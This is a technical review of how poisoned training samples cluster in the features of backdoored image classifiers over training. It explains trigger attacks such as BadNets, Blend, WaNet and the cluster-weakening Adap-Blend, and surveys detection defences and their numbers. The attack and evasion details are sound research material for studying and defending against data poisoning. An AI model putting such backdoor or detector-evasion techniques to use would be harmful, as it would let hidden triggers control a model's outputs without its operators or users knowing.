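# How the cluster of poisoned samples forms and changes while a backdoored network is trained

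## What is the poisoned-sample cluster, and how is it followed through training?

A backdoor attack gives an attacker hidden control over a neural network's predictions while leaving the network accurate on ordinary inputs. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small sticker or a faint overlay, and a target class, then plants training samples that carry the trigger and the target label. A network trained on these poisoned samples tends to assign any input with the trigger to the target class, whatever the input depicts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. In the trained network's internal representations, the poisoned samples often form a separate group from the clean samples of the target class, called the poisoned cluster.

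Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the standard example from a collection of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. They copied images of stop signs, put a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The network they trained on the enlarged collection classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a check on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

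Very few poisoned samples can be enough to implant a backdoor. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images and reached an attack success rate above 90% in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.

Both of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples come from other classes and carry a false label. Anyone who looks at the picture can see that a stop sign has been labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack avoids this weakness because the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. However, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* that clean-label attacks usually work less well and sometimes create no backdoor at all.

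Four attacks recur in the research on the cluster:

- BadNets stamps a small patch on an image and relabels it.
- Blend, which comes from the face-recognition study, mixes a second image T faintly into the whole of the original x, as (1 − α)x + αT, and relabels the result.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, so that the distortion itself is the trigger, and relabels it.
- The label-consistent attack (LC) first perturbs images of the target class so that their natural content is harder to learn from, then adds a trigger and keeps the true label.

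### Two populations under one label

In an image classifier, a feature extractor turns the image into a vector h, called the penultimate features. A final linear layer then computes a score w_c · h + b_c for each class c, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses a small ResNet-20 network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, in which h has 64 numbers.

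Only the differences between scores affect the output. With ten classes, those differences depend on at most nine directions in the feature space, so at least 55 of the 64 directions do not affect the label or the network's confidence in it. Two images can therefore be far apart in the feature space and still get the same output.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on some pictures of cats and labels them "airplane", the target class. The network can recognise a clean airplane by its wings. A patched cat has no wings, and the network must still classify unpatched cats as cats, so it has to rely on the patch to classify the poisoned samples as airplanes. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference in what the network relies on to be visible in the features. They added that the network learns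 to distinguish the source class from the target class but is not similarly trained to distinguish one airplane from another.

To test how much the cluster depends on the training method, Huang and colleagues trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images both in the usual way, with labels, and with SimCLR, which learns features without labels. With labels, the BadNets and LC samples each formed a separate cluster. Under SimCLR, they lay close to images of their true class, which for LC is also the target class. Poisoned images alone are therefore not enough to produce a separate cluster. The labels may not explain the whole difference, however, because SimCLR also distorts its training images heavily, which damages the trigger.

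The poisoned share of the target class, ε, depends on more than the poisoning rate, which is the share of the whole training set that the attacker has poisoned. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. If the attacker moves 1% of each of the other nine classes into the target class, the target class gains 9 × 50 = 450 poisoned images, and ε = 450/5,450, or about 8%. Moving 10% of each adds 4,500 images and raises ε to 4,500/9,500, or about 47%.

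| Poisoning of CIFAR-10 | Poisoned samples in target class | Size of target class | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of each other class, relabelled | 450 | 5,450 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 10% of each other class, relabelled | 4,500 | 9,500 | 9% | 47.4% |
| 10% of the target class, labels kept | 500 | 5,000 | 1% | 10% |

When 8% of the class is poisoned, the class mean stays close to the clean samples, but at 47% it lies almost halfway between the clean and poisoned groups, where there may be hardly any samples. Comparisons between attacks can therefore mislead if the poisoned share differs. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of every class in their dirty-label runs but only 10% of the target class in their clean-label runs. Poisoned samples thus made up about half of the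 target class in the dirty-label runs and a tenth in the clean-label runs, so a difference between the runs need not come from the trigger.

### The gap and the standardised separation

The gap Δ is the vector from the mean feature of the clean target-class samples to the mean feature of the poisoned ones:

Δ = μ_poisoned − μ_clean

The distance between the two means, ‖Δ‖, is in feature units, so it changes when the network's features grow or shrink as a whole during training. The standardised separation, ‖Δ‖/s, accounts for this by dividing the distance by the spread of the samples along the line through the two means. To calculate s, we project every sample onto that line, find each group's variance around its own mean, and take the square root of the average of the two variances.

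The clean and poisoned groups can move closer together during training and still become easier to tell apart, as an example with two-coordinate features shows. Suppose that at some epoch the clean mean is (6, 1) and the poisoned mean is (7.8, 3.4). The gap between them is (1.8, 2.4), which has length 3. If each group has a spread of 1 along the gap, the standardised separation (length divided by spread) is 3. If the groups are also bell-shaped, a cut halfway between the means puts about 7% of each group on the wrong side. Fifty epochs later, the gap has shrunk to (0.9, 1.2), with length 1.5, but the spread has fallen to 0.25. The separation is now 6, and a halfway cut misclassifies only about 0.1% of each group.

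### How detection work established the cluster

Two studies from 2018 made the cluster well known by using it to find poisoned data. Chen and colleagues called their method activation clustering. They took the last hidden layer's output for all training samples of a class, reduced it to ten dimensions, and split the samples into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around centres. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of the data poisoned, the groups matched the true division between clean and poisoned samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the network had created most of the separation. With 33% of the data poisoned, however, clustering the pixels was 90.8% accurate.

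K-means with two clusters splits a class in two whether or not the data contain two distinct groups. Chen and colleagues noticed that clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poisoned samples usually split 85/15, so they proposed relative size as one sign of poisoning. This sign fails when 47% of the class is poisoned, because a split in that proportion is as even as a clean class's.

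Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, started from the variance of the features. If both groups have variance s² along the gap, the variance of the mixed class in that direction is

s² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

In the example above, with s = 1 and a gap of 3, the second term is 0.68 when ε is 8% and 2.24 when it is 47%. If the gap is large enough, the class therefore varies most along the direction of the gap. The method finds that direction by singular value decomposition, scores each sample by its squared distance from the class mean along it, and removes the samples with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues proved that this works when ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. The condition holds for gaps of at least 8.5σ when ε is 8% and 3.6σ when it is 47%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and they did not try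 to make its constants tight.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The features came from the second-to-last residual unit, a little before the final linear layer. When car images with the trigger were added to the cat class, the largest singular value of the features rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. This is consistent with the poisoned images adding one strong new direction. In the listed ResNet runs with 500 poisoned images, at most 7 remained after removal. In one run with 250, 57 remained, and the backdoor in that run was also weak, with an attack success rate of 74%.

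The two methods remain in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, scores samples by their projection onto the top singular direction. Clusters also appear outside image classifiers. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that triggered inputs form outlying clusters in the final layer of a poisoned language model. But a backdoor does not always produce a cluster. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied spectral signatures to 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and for most pairs of classes detected none of the poisoned images. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found no apparent cluster in speech language models under one of its attacks.

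### The training timeline

The two 2018 methods examine a network after training, so they cannot show when the cluster forms. The timing can be described by epoch (one pass through the training set) and by phase of training. Qi and colleagues, for instance, trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. In the early epochs, accuracy climbs fast and the features change a great deal. Later, the network may reach zero training error, meaning that it classifies every training sample correctly, including the poisoned ones. Training beyond that point is called the terminal phase. The loss can still fall during this phase because the network can become more confident, so the features keep moving. Neural collapse, the contraction of each class towards its own mean, begins in this phase.

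Liu and colleagues divide training differently, into four phases (early learning, transition, compression and final convergence). They base these on the mutual information between the input and the last hidden layer, which measures how much can be learned about the image from the layer's features. Their final phase doesn't have to coincide with the terminal phase, because it isn't defined by training error.

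To follow the cluster, a researcher saves the penultimate features of every sample with the target label at each epoch and records which samples are poisoned. Unlike a defender, the researcher knows this because they planted the poison. Saving 64 features for each of 5,450 samples over 200 epochs takes only about 280 megabytes, or 70 million numbers.

Such a record can distinguish changes during training that would look the same in a single plot at the end. If the gap and the spread both halve, the class has contracted as a whole and the separation relative to the spread is unchanged. If the gap shrinks faster than the spread, the cluster is merging with the clean samples. If the spread shrinks faster, the cluster is becoming more distinct, even though the means are moving closer together. The record also shows whether the gap keeps the same direction across epochs or the network replaces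 an early representation of the trigger with another.

Poisoned samples and clean target-class samples need to be measured separately throughout training. Liu and colleagues computed their information measure for each group and for a mixture of both. Under BadNets, the target class as a whole had a higher value than other classes, but only the separate measurements showed that the excess came entirely from the poisoned samples.

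Saving the network once per epoch may also be too infrequent to capture the cluster forming. With batches of 128 images, one epoch of CIFAR-10 is about 390 weight updates. If the cluster forms within the first few hundred updates, it will already be in place at the first save.

### What a t-SNE plot can and cannot show

Most published pictures of the cluster are t-SNE plots, which place high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near each other. T-SNE turns distances into neighbour probabilities, using a separate length scale for each point, and then arranges the points on the plane to match those probabilities. Because the scale adapts to each point's surroundings, a tight cluster and a loose one can take up similar areas, so a cluster's size on the plot is a poor guide to its spread in the original space.

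Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that for any clustered dataset there is another with arbitrarily weaker separation and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots. This is because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the neighbour probabilities unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. If 100 is added to each squared distance, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of 4%, but the plot can be identical.

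t-SNE can also miss clusters that exist, as *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) showed on real datasets. Plots from different epochs are also hard to compare, because each is optimised separately and has its own layout. If two islands move closer together from plot to plot, that is a reason to compute the gap and the spread in the original features, but the plots can't replace that calculation.

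### Poisoned training samples and triggered test inputs

The cluster consists of training samples, but the attack success rate (ASR) is measured on test inputs, which can behave differently even with the same trigger. The network is trained to fit the poisoned samples, so at zero training error it classifies all of them as the target class by definition. It hasn't been trained on the triggered test inputs, so the ASR can still be well below 100%. In a clean-label attack, the content differs too. If the target class is airplane, for example, the poisoned samples are airplanes with the trigger, while a test input might be a cat with the trigger.

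Sometimes the trigger differs between training and test. Qi and colleagues designed an attack to weaken the cluster, using a variant of Blend that cuts the overlay into 16 pieces and applies a random half of them to each poisoned sample at 15% opacity. At test time, the attacker applies the whole overlay at 20% opacity. The test inputs therefore carry a stronger signal than any poisoned training sample, and there is no reason to expect their features to fall where those of the poisoned samples lie.

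## When does the cluster appear, and why can it appear so early?

Under many attacks, poisoned samples form their own cluster within the first ten epochs of training on CIFAR-10. *CSC* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this early clustering and bases a defence on it, but does not identify the epoch in which the cluster first appears. Training losses also show that networks often fit poisoned samples within about two epochs, long before they fit most clean ones. This is probably because the trigger repeats in every poisoned sample, while the natural content of a class varies from image to image.

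### Clustering the features of the first ten epochs

CSC, short for Cluster Segregation Concealment, trains a ResNet-18 network in the usual way for 100 epochs. After each of the first ten, it goes through the whole training set in four steps:

1. It computes the penultimate features of every sample.
2. It reduces them to a low-dimensional map with t-SNE.
3. It groups the points on the map with an algorithm called DBSCAN.
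4. It flags suspicious clusters and adds their members to a pool.

After the tenth epoch, CSC treats every sample in the pool as poisoned, even if it was added in only one epoch. Once training ends, it retrains the final layer to break the link between the trigger and the target class.

DBSCAN finds crowded regions by counting the points within a fixed radius of each point (*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, 2023). A point with enough neighbours is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, together with the less crowded points at their edge. A point that is not within the radius of any core point is an outlier. Unlike k-means, DBSCAN does not need the number of clusters in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as a single cluster.

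Shi and colleagues describe their flagging rule in two ways. In one version, a cluster is suspicious if it is not the largest and its samples carry either a single label or every label in the dataset. In the other, every cluster except the largest is suspicious. Only the second version would flag a small cluster containing both cats and dogs.

Both versions would flag a clean class that formed its own cluster, because its samples share one label and the cluster is not the largest. High precision therefore requires the clean classes to stay together in one large cluster through all ten epochs. Shi and colleagues report that clean samples gather in dominant clusters early in training. But accuracy rises quickly in these epochs, and they do not show how long the clean classes stay together.

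They measured detection by precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples that are flagged). The table gives both measures for the method and the two 2018 methods on five of the ten attacks they tried on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues designed the Adap-Blend attack to weaken the cluster.

| Attack | Spectral signatures (precision / recall, %) | Activation clustering (precision / recall, %) | CSC (precision / recall, %) |
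|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.7 / 38.2 | 37.2 / 80.9 | 100 / 94.9 |
| Blend | 20.9 / 65.2 | 23.7 / 100 | 98.9 / 100 |
| WaNet | 4.3 / 12.6 | 24.5 / 96.5 | 98.5 / 96.4 |
| Label-consistent | 1.8 / 9.7 | 1.2 / 14.3 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Adap-Blend | 17.3 / 64.5 | 61.3 / 81.2 | 98.2 / 84.6 |

CSC's advantage is mostly precision. If an attacker poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 training images with WaNet, CSC would flag about 4,820 poisoned images and 73 clean ones at the rates in the table. Activation clustering would flag almost the same number of poisoned images, but also about 14,900 clean ones.

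The BadNets row may describe an unusual version of the attack, in which the false label depends on the original class and the poisoned samples therefore carry all ten labels. This would fit Shi and colleagues' description of BadNets as a "multi-target" scenario. It would also fit the attack's success rate, which is 89% without a defence in their main comparison but at least 98.9% in their separate runs at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. This version might also explain why the first flagging rule covers clusters with every label.

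The radius also matters. Shi and colleagues set it to 3 after comparing precision and recall on CIFAR-10 under three kinds of attack, a comparison that requires knowing which samples are poisoned. A defender without that knowledge might do worse. The number of neighbours required for a core point mattered much less, and results hardly changed between 10 and 70.

### What the pooled epochs show about timing

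CSC's 95% recall on BadNets doesn't show when the cluster formed or how many poisoned samples it held at any one time, because a sample enters CSC's pool if it falls in a suspicious cluster in any of the ten epochs. If a random 26% of the poisoned samples fell in a suspicious cluster in each epoch, independently of the other epochs, the pool would end up with 1 − 0.74¹⁰, or 95%, of them, even though about three quarters were outside the cluster at any one time. Real epochs are unlikely to be independent. But the recall would also be 95% if no cluster existed until epoch 9 and 95% of the poisoned samples then joined it at once.

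The high precision is stronger evidence, because false flags also accumulate over the first ten epochs. The pool contains almost no clean samples, so hardly any clean sample fell in a suspicious cluster in any of those epochs. At least one epoch must therefore have produced a cluster made up almost entirely of poisoned samples.

Shi and colleagues don't report precision or recall for single epochs, so we can't tell from their results in which epoch the cluster appeared. They pooled the epochs because training is unstable at the start and detection from a single epoch tends to be worse, which suggests that the cluster is clearer in some epochs than in others. Their t-SNE plot shows the poisoned samples in a separate group, but its caption gives the time only as "the early training stage".

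The missing dates matter most for WaNet. Liu and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned samples stayed mixed with clean ones early in training, while Blend's quickly formed a compact cluster. CSC's 96.4% recall on WaNet is compatible with this finding if the samples separated later within the ten epochs.

The table also can't show that early features separate the two groups better than late ones, because CSC differs from the 2018 methods in its clustering algorithm and its use of t-SNE, as well as in the epochs it examines. And we can't infer the size of the standardised separation at epoch 10 from success on a t-SNE map.

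Another defence, HARVEY, provides some independent evidence that the cluster forms early, although the training was unusual. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with Blend, trained a network for 20 epochs and kept the half of the training set with the lowest loss. They then trained a new network on that half for ten epochs and, for one epoch, trained it to get the other half wrong. The new network's features formed two clusters that separated poisoned from clean samples, including clean samples of the target class. However, if all 5,000 poisoned images were in the low-loss half, they made up 20% of it rather than 10%, so this network may have learned the trigger earlier than an ordinary one would.

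### Evidence from the training loss

The loss on a sample is low when the network assigns a high probability to the sample's label. Researchers can track the loss separately for poisoned and clean samples to see which the network fits first.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared the training loss on poisoned and clean samples for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Under all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned samples in the first few epochs. Under six, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs, or about 780 weight updates. The three slower attacks were SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a wave pattern, and two attacks that manipulate the network's features. Raising the poisoning rate made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster.

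This contradicted an earlier study, which had found that networks were more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training. Li and colleagues pointed out that the earlier study covered only simple BadNets attacks. They ran their own attacks without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) because augmentation weakens backdoors. Networks trained with augmentation may therefore take longer to fit the poisoned samples.

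Li and colleagues found that discarding low-loss samples early in training, for example at epoch 5, is an ineffective defense. Although poisoned samples reach a low loss sooner on average, some still have a high loss at that point, and the stronger attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting does not help either, because many clean samples also have a low loss after about epoch 20.

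Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), changes the training objective to keep the two groups apart for longer. For a sample with loss ℓ and a threshold γ of 0.5, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

During training, ABL lowers a sample's loss while it is above 0.5 and raises it once it falls below. Clean samples therefore hover around a loss of 0.5, where the network gives their label a probability of 61%. The loss on poisoned samples falls so fast that many get well below the threshold anyway. After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of the training set with the lowest loss. In a test with BadNets, this selection was imprecise without a threshold and improved as soon as Li and colleagues introduced one.

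A low loss on poisoned samples does not guarantee that they form a separate cluster. The network must have learned to respond to the trigger, but in principle it could give cat images with the trigger patch the same features as clean airplane images. The loss therefore shows when the network learned the trigger, but determining when the cluster appeared requires examining the features.

Zhao and Wressnegger ran into a related problem when they kept training their network on low-loss samples for several more rounds to strengthen the backdoor. By the last round, most clean samples of the target class had a low loss too, so a loss threshold grouped them with the poisoned ones. To recover the clean samples, they had to go back to the network from the first round. They concluded that no fixed threshold can divide a dataset exactly, even though most of the samples with the lowest loss are poisoned.

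### Attacks that networks do not fit first

Later work found that some attacks reverse the order. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) recorded each sample's loss at every epoch, which they call its loss trajectory. With a white square as the trigger and a backdoor that works on images of any class, poisoned samples always had a lower average loss than clean ones, as Li and colleagues would expect.

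When the same kind of trigger worked only on images of one source class, however, the two averages overlapped, and the loss on poisoned samples was often higher. It also fluctuated more from epoch to epoch until about epoch 50. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, the loss on poisoned samples was higher throughout. Gao and colleagues used a poisoning rate of only 0.05% for this attack, or 25 images out of 50,000.

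*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) also reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs learned some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. Its detector, BaDLoss, therefore compares each sample's whole loss trajectory with those of clean samples, rather than looking for low losses, and discards the samples that differ most.

Shi and colleagues' comparison of defences also shows how much the loss signal depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, at least 94% of the samples that ABL isolated were poisoned under Blend and under Trojan, which uses a trigger optimised against a network. The share was 37% for SIG, 30% for WaNet and 3.5% for Adap-Blend. It was only 1.9% for BadNets, although Li and colleagues had found BadNets easy to isolate. If the BadNets run did use several target labels, that could explain the difference.

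Averages also make the groups look more distinct than they are. Even for the white square trigger that worked on every class, Gao and colleagues found the trajectories of individual poisoned samples scattered among the clean ones on a t-SNE plot. To separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, their defence, Telltale, drops the epochs before the network converges, compresses the rest of each trajectory, converts it into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and groups the results with DBSCAN.

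In 120-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, Telltale discarded the loss records from at least the first 86 epochs. Using the rest, it found 99.9% of the poisoned samples under BadNets, 99.8% under Blend and 97.3% under WaNet, while flagging at most 0.22% of the clean ones. Loss records can therefore be more informative late in training than early. This is compatible with an early cluster, because Telltale uses fluctuations in each sample's loss rather than the penultimate features.

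Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the missed WaNet samples contribute nothing to the backdoor and behave like clean data. If so, some poisoned samples may never join the cluster, and a recall slightly below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a detector was run too early.

### A toy model of learning speed

A very simple model illustrates why a network can learn a trigger first and why some attacks are exceptions. Its numbers are not measurements of any real network.

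Suppose a linear model scores the target class with a weighted sum of features, and all weights start at zero. The trigger is a feature with strength a that appears in a fraction p of the training data. The natural feature of the target class has strength b and appears in a fraction 1/K of the data, where K is the number of classes. The two features are orthogonal, so changing the weight on one does not affect the response to the other.

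At the start of training, the weight on a feature grows in proportion to how often the feature appears and how strong it is. The weight on the trigger therefore grows at a rate near p·a. The trigger adds its weight times its strength to a sample's score, so this contribution grows at a rate near p·a². By the same reasoning, the contribution of the class feature grows at a rate near b²/K. The trigger is ahead if

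p·a² > b²/K, or a > b/√(pK)

With ten classes and a poisoning rate of 1%, a must exceed about 3.2b. The required strength depends heavily on the poisoning rate:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images in CIFAR-10 | Trigger strength needed to learn it first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 25 | 14.1b |
| 1% | 500 | 3.2b |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1.4b |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1.0b |

These figures probably exaggerate the strength that a real trigger needs, because images within a class vary. Some airplane images show a jet from the side, and others show a propeller plane against clouds. If each of the ten classes has ten equally common variants with separate features, each feature appears in only 1% of the data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger is as common as each variant, so it is ahead whenever a exceeds b.

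The model also suggests how the poisoned samples form a cluster. If it minimises squared error, each contribution approaches its final value exponentially. With a = 5b and p = 1%, the trigger has reached 82% of its final contribution when the class features have reached half of theirs. Suppose that a network's features grow in step with these contributions, and that three coordinates represent airplane content, cat content and the trigger. At that point, a clean airplane is at (0.5, 0, 0), a clean cat at (0, 0.5, 0) and a patched cat at (0, 0.5, 0.82).

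The patched cat is 0.82 from the clean cat and about 1.1 from the airplane, while the two clean images are 0.71 apart. The poisoned samples move away from all clean images before the clean classes move as far from one another. CSC needs roughly this arrangement, with one large clean cluster and a separate poisoned one.

Several of the exceptions also fit the model. At Narcissus's poisoning rate, the trigger would need 14 times the strength of the class feature. Under Adap-Blend, two poisoned samples share only four of the 16 overlay pieces on average, which cuts the growth rate to about a quarter. The whole overlay needs to be twice as strong to compensate. This may help explain why Adap-Blend has CSC's lowest recall.

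If a backdoor is limited to one source class, the network has to learn some of the natural features before it can fit the poisoned samples. For example, if the training data include triggered cats labelled as airplanes and triggered dogs labelled as dogs, the network cannot rely on the trigger alone and must also distinguish cats from dogs.

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image of an airplane also has the natural features of an airplane. Once the model can predict the label from these, little error remains to increase the weight on the trigger. Under squared error, if the model learns the class feature mainly from clean samples, the trigger contributes at most pKa²/b² of a full score, where p is the poisoning rate, K is the number of classes, and a and b are the strengths of the trigger and the class feature. With equal strengths, ten classes and a poisoning rate of 1%, this is a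 tenth. The label-consistent attack counters this by perturbing the natural content, which in effect lowers b.

### Li and Liu's analysis of a convolutional network

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) studies the same competition in a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained. In each input, one patch contains one of K orthogonal natural features, and the other patches contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and changes the label. There are only two classes, so K is not the number of classes here.

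The main difference from the linear model is that each filter cubes its response (and divides by three) while the response is small. A filter that barely responds to a pattern therefore learns it very slowly at first. If g is a filter's response to the trigger, then early in training, with constants left out,

dg/dt ≈ p·a²·g²

The response reaches a substantial size after a time of about 1/(p·a²·g₀), where g₀ is its value at the start. Because the filters start with small random weights of typical size σ, g₀ is about σa. The times needed to learn the trigger and the natural features are then

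T_trigger ≈ 1/(pσa³) and T_natural ≈ K/(σb³)

The third power appears because a strong trigger both produces a larger response from the start and speeds up learning. The network learns the trigger first if (a/b)³ is much larger than 1/(pK). For pK = 0.1, as in the example with ten classes and a rate of 1%, the two times are equal when a is about 2.2b, compared with 3.2b in the linear model.

This cubed condition comes from an informal derivation. Li and Liu's theorem requires (a/b)² to be much larger than 1/(pK), which is stricter at low poisoning rates and has the same form as the linear model's condition. When the theorem's condition holds, the network reaches a high attack success rate before it reaches high accuracy on clean inputs. In both analyses, a larger K lets an attacker succeed with a weaker trigger, because each natural feature becomes rarer.

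Growth of this kind is abrupt. If a filter's response grows from 0.01 to 1, it takes about half of the total time just to reach 0.02. A cluster that depended on such a response could seem to appear suddenly between two saved epochs, even though the network had been learning the trigger from the start.

The proof covers dirty-label attacks in which the trigger is orthogonal to every natural feature and the poisoning rate tends to zero as the dataset grows. It is about the network's outputs, so it does not predict the size of the gap in penultimate features. In an experiment with BadNets on CIFAR-10, Li and Liu found that triggered test inputs and clean target-class inputs did not cluster together in a trained network's features. The loss on poisoned data also fell faster than the loss on clean data in the first five epochs, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

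The predicted timing can be checked against their experiments on MNIST, which recorded how long it took, apparently in epochs, for the attack success rate to stay above 95%. With 10,000 training images, this time fell by half, from 18 at a poisoning rate of 2% to 9 at a rate of 10%. Both models correctly predict a decrease but overestimate its size. They predict that the time needed to learn the trigger is inversely proportional to the poisoning rate, so it should have fallen to a fifth.

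The number of epochs also depended on the size of the dataset. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it was 19 with 4,000 training images and 9 with 10,000. The total number of images processed changed much less, from 76,000 to 90,000. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that would be fewer than two epochs. The similarity to the two epochs that Li and colleagues observed may be a coincidence, since MNIST is an easier dataset and the studies measured different things. But a backdoor that seems to form almost immediately on a large dataset can take many epochs on a small one.

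## Does the cluster follow the same course under every attack?

The cluster's course depends on the attack. Liu and colleagues followed four attacks through training on CIFAR-10. They report that poisoned samples separated early under BadNets and Blend and late under WaNet, while those from the label-consistent attack (LC) merged into the target class. Their evidence is t-SNE plots at a few chosen epochs and estimates of mutual information. The LC result is the least certain of the four, because other studies found that LC samples formed their own cluster.

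### Tracking the features with mutual information

Liu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Training lasted 120 epochs without data augmentation. The main dirty-label runs used a poisoning rate of 10%. The main information curves for LC come from runs with 25% of the target class poisoned, although the caption of the feature plots gives 10% for every attack.

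For the images X of a class and their features T in the last hidden layer, mutual information (how much the features reveal about the images) is

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))]

Suppose a class contains 5,000 equally likely images. Identifying one of them takes log 5,000, or 8.5 nats, of information (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). If the features can be used only to tell which of ten equal subgroups an image belongs to, I(X;T) is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

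In an ordinary network, I(X;T) stays at log n for n images throughout training, because the network computes one exact vector for each image, and that vector identifies the image unless two vectors coincide. Liu and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 after the network's activations and kept it on during training. With the noise, images whose features differ by much less than 0.4 are hard to tell apart, so I(X;T) falls as a group of samples contracts.

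The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a bell-shaped group with spread s along one direction. If the noise has standard deviation γ, that direction carries

½ log(1 + s²/γ²)

With γ = 0.4, a fall in the spread from 1 to 0.25 cuts the information from 0.99 to 0.16 nats, even if the standardised separation grows. A low I(X;T) for the poisoned samples therefore means only that they are close to one another, and they may still be far from the clean samples.

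Liu and colleagues estimated I(X;T) with InfoNCE, in which a small second network receives the noisy features of one image and has to pick that image out from 512 others. The more often it succeeds, the more information the features contain about the image. In its standard form, the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, here log 513, or about 6.2 nats, so it would underestimate any value above that limit.

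The method estimated the information between the presence of a trigger and the label at 0.1929 nats, close to the true value of 0.1936. This is much easier to estimate than the information that hundreds of features carry about the images of one class, for which no true value is known.

A second measure, I(T;Y_pred), relates the features to the network's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues interpret it as the network's confidence. This interpretation is doubtful within a single class. A network that gave every sample the same confident prediction would score zero, so a low value does not necessarily mean that the network is uncertain.

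The four phases of training follow the curve of I(X;T):

- In early learning, the curve rises quickly.
- The transition comes near its peak.
- In the compression phase, the curve falls as the network discards detail that it doesn't need for the label.
- In final convergence, the representation settles.

### The four courses

Under BadNets, the poisoned samples quickly formed a distinct cluster, stayed apart from the clean samples and later split into sub-clusters. Their I(X;T) remained higher than that of clean samples. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "dual" information. In their account, the network first learns the patch, which creates the cluster, and then also represents the original content, which divides it. The patch covers only a few pixels, and the filters that the network needs for clean cats probably still respond to the rest of a patched cat labelled "airplane", even though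 the loss on that image does not reward representing the cat.

Under **Blend**, the poisoned samples formed a compact, detached cluster early and kept it throughout. Their I(X;T) fell almost to zero, so under the noise they were nearly indistinguishable from one another. If they had kept ten equal, well-separated sub-clusters, the value would have been at least 2.3 nats. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the overlay, which they say damages the natural content of the whole image, so that the network retains only the trigger. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and at the 20% opacity that Qi and colleagues treat as standard, the original image still makes up 80% of the mix. Comparing several opacities would show whether damage to the content is the cause.

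Under WaNet, the poisoned samples started out mixed with the clean ones and separated only in the compression and convergence phases, forming a looser cluster than Blend's. Their final I(X;T) was also higher than Blend's. Liu and colleagues attribute both results to WaNet's slight warping, which leaves the natural content largely intact.

It is unclear how late WaNet's samples separate, because Liu and colleagues describe the separation by phase, not by epoch. Hou, Luo and colleagues (*FLARE*, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with WaNet and found that the attack success rate approached 100% within the first ten epochs. CSC also flagged most WaNet samples within ten epochs. Either the separation in Liu and colleagues' runs falls within a similar period, or something in their training delayed it. The noise could have caused a delay, because it could hide a slight distortion of the image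 more easily than it could hide a patch.

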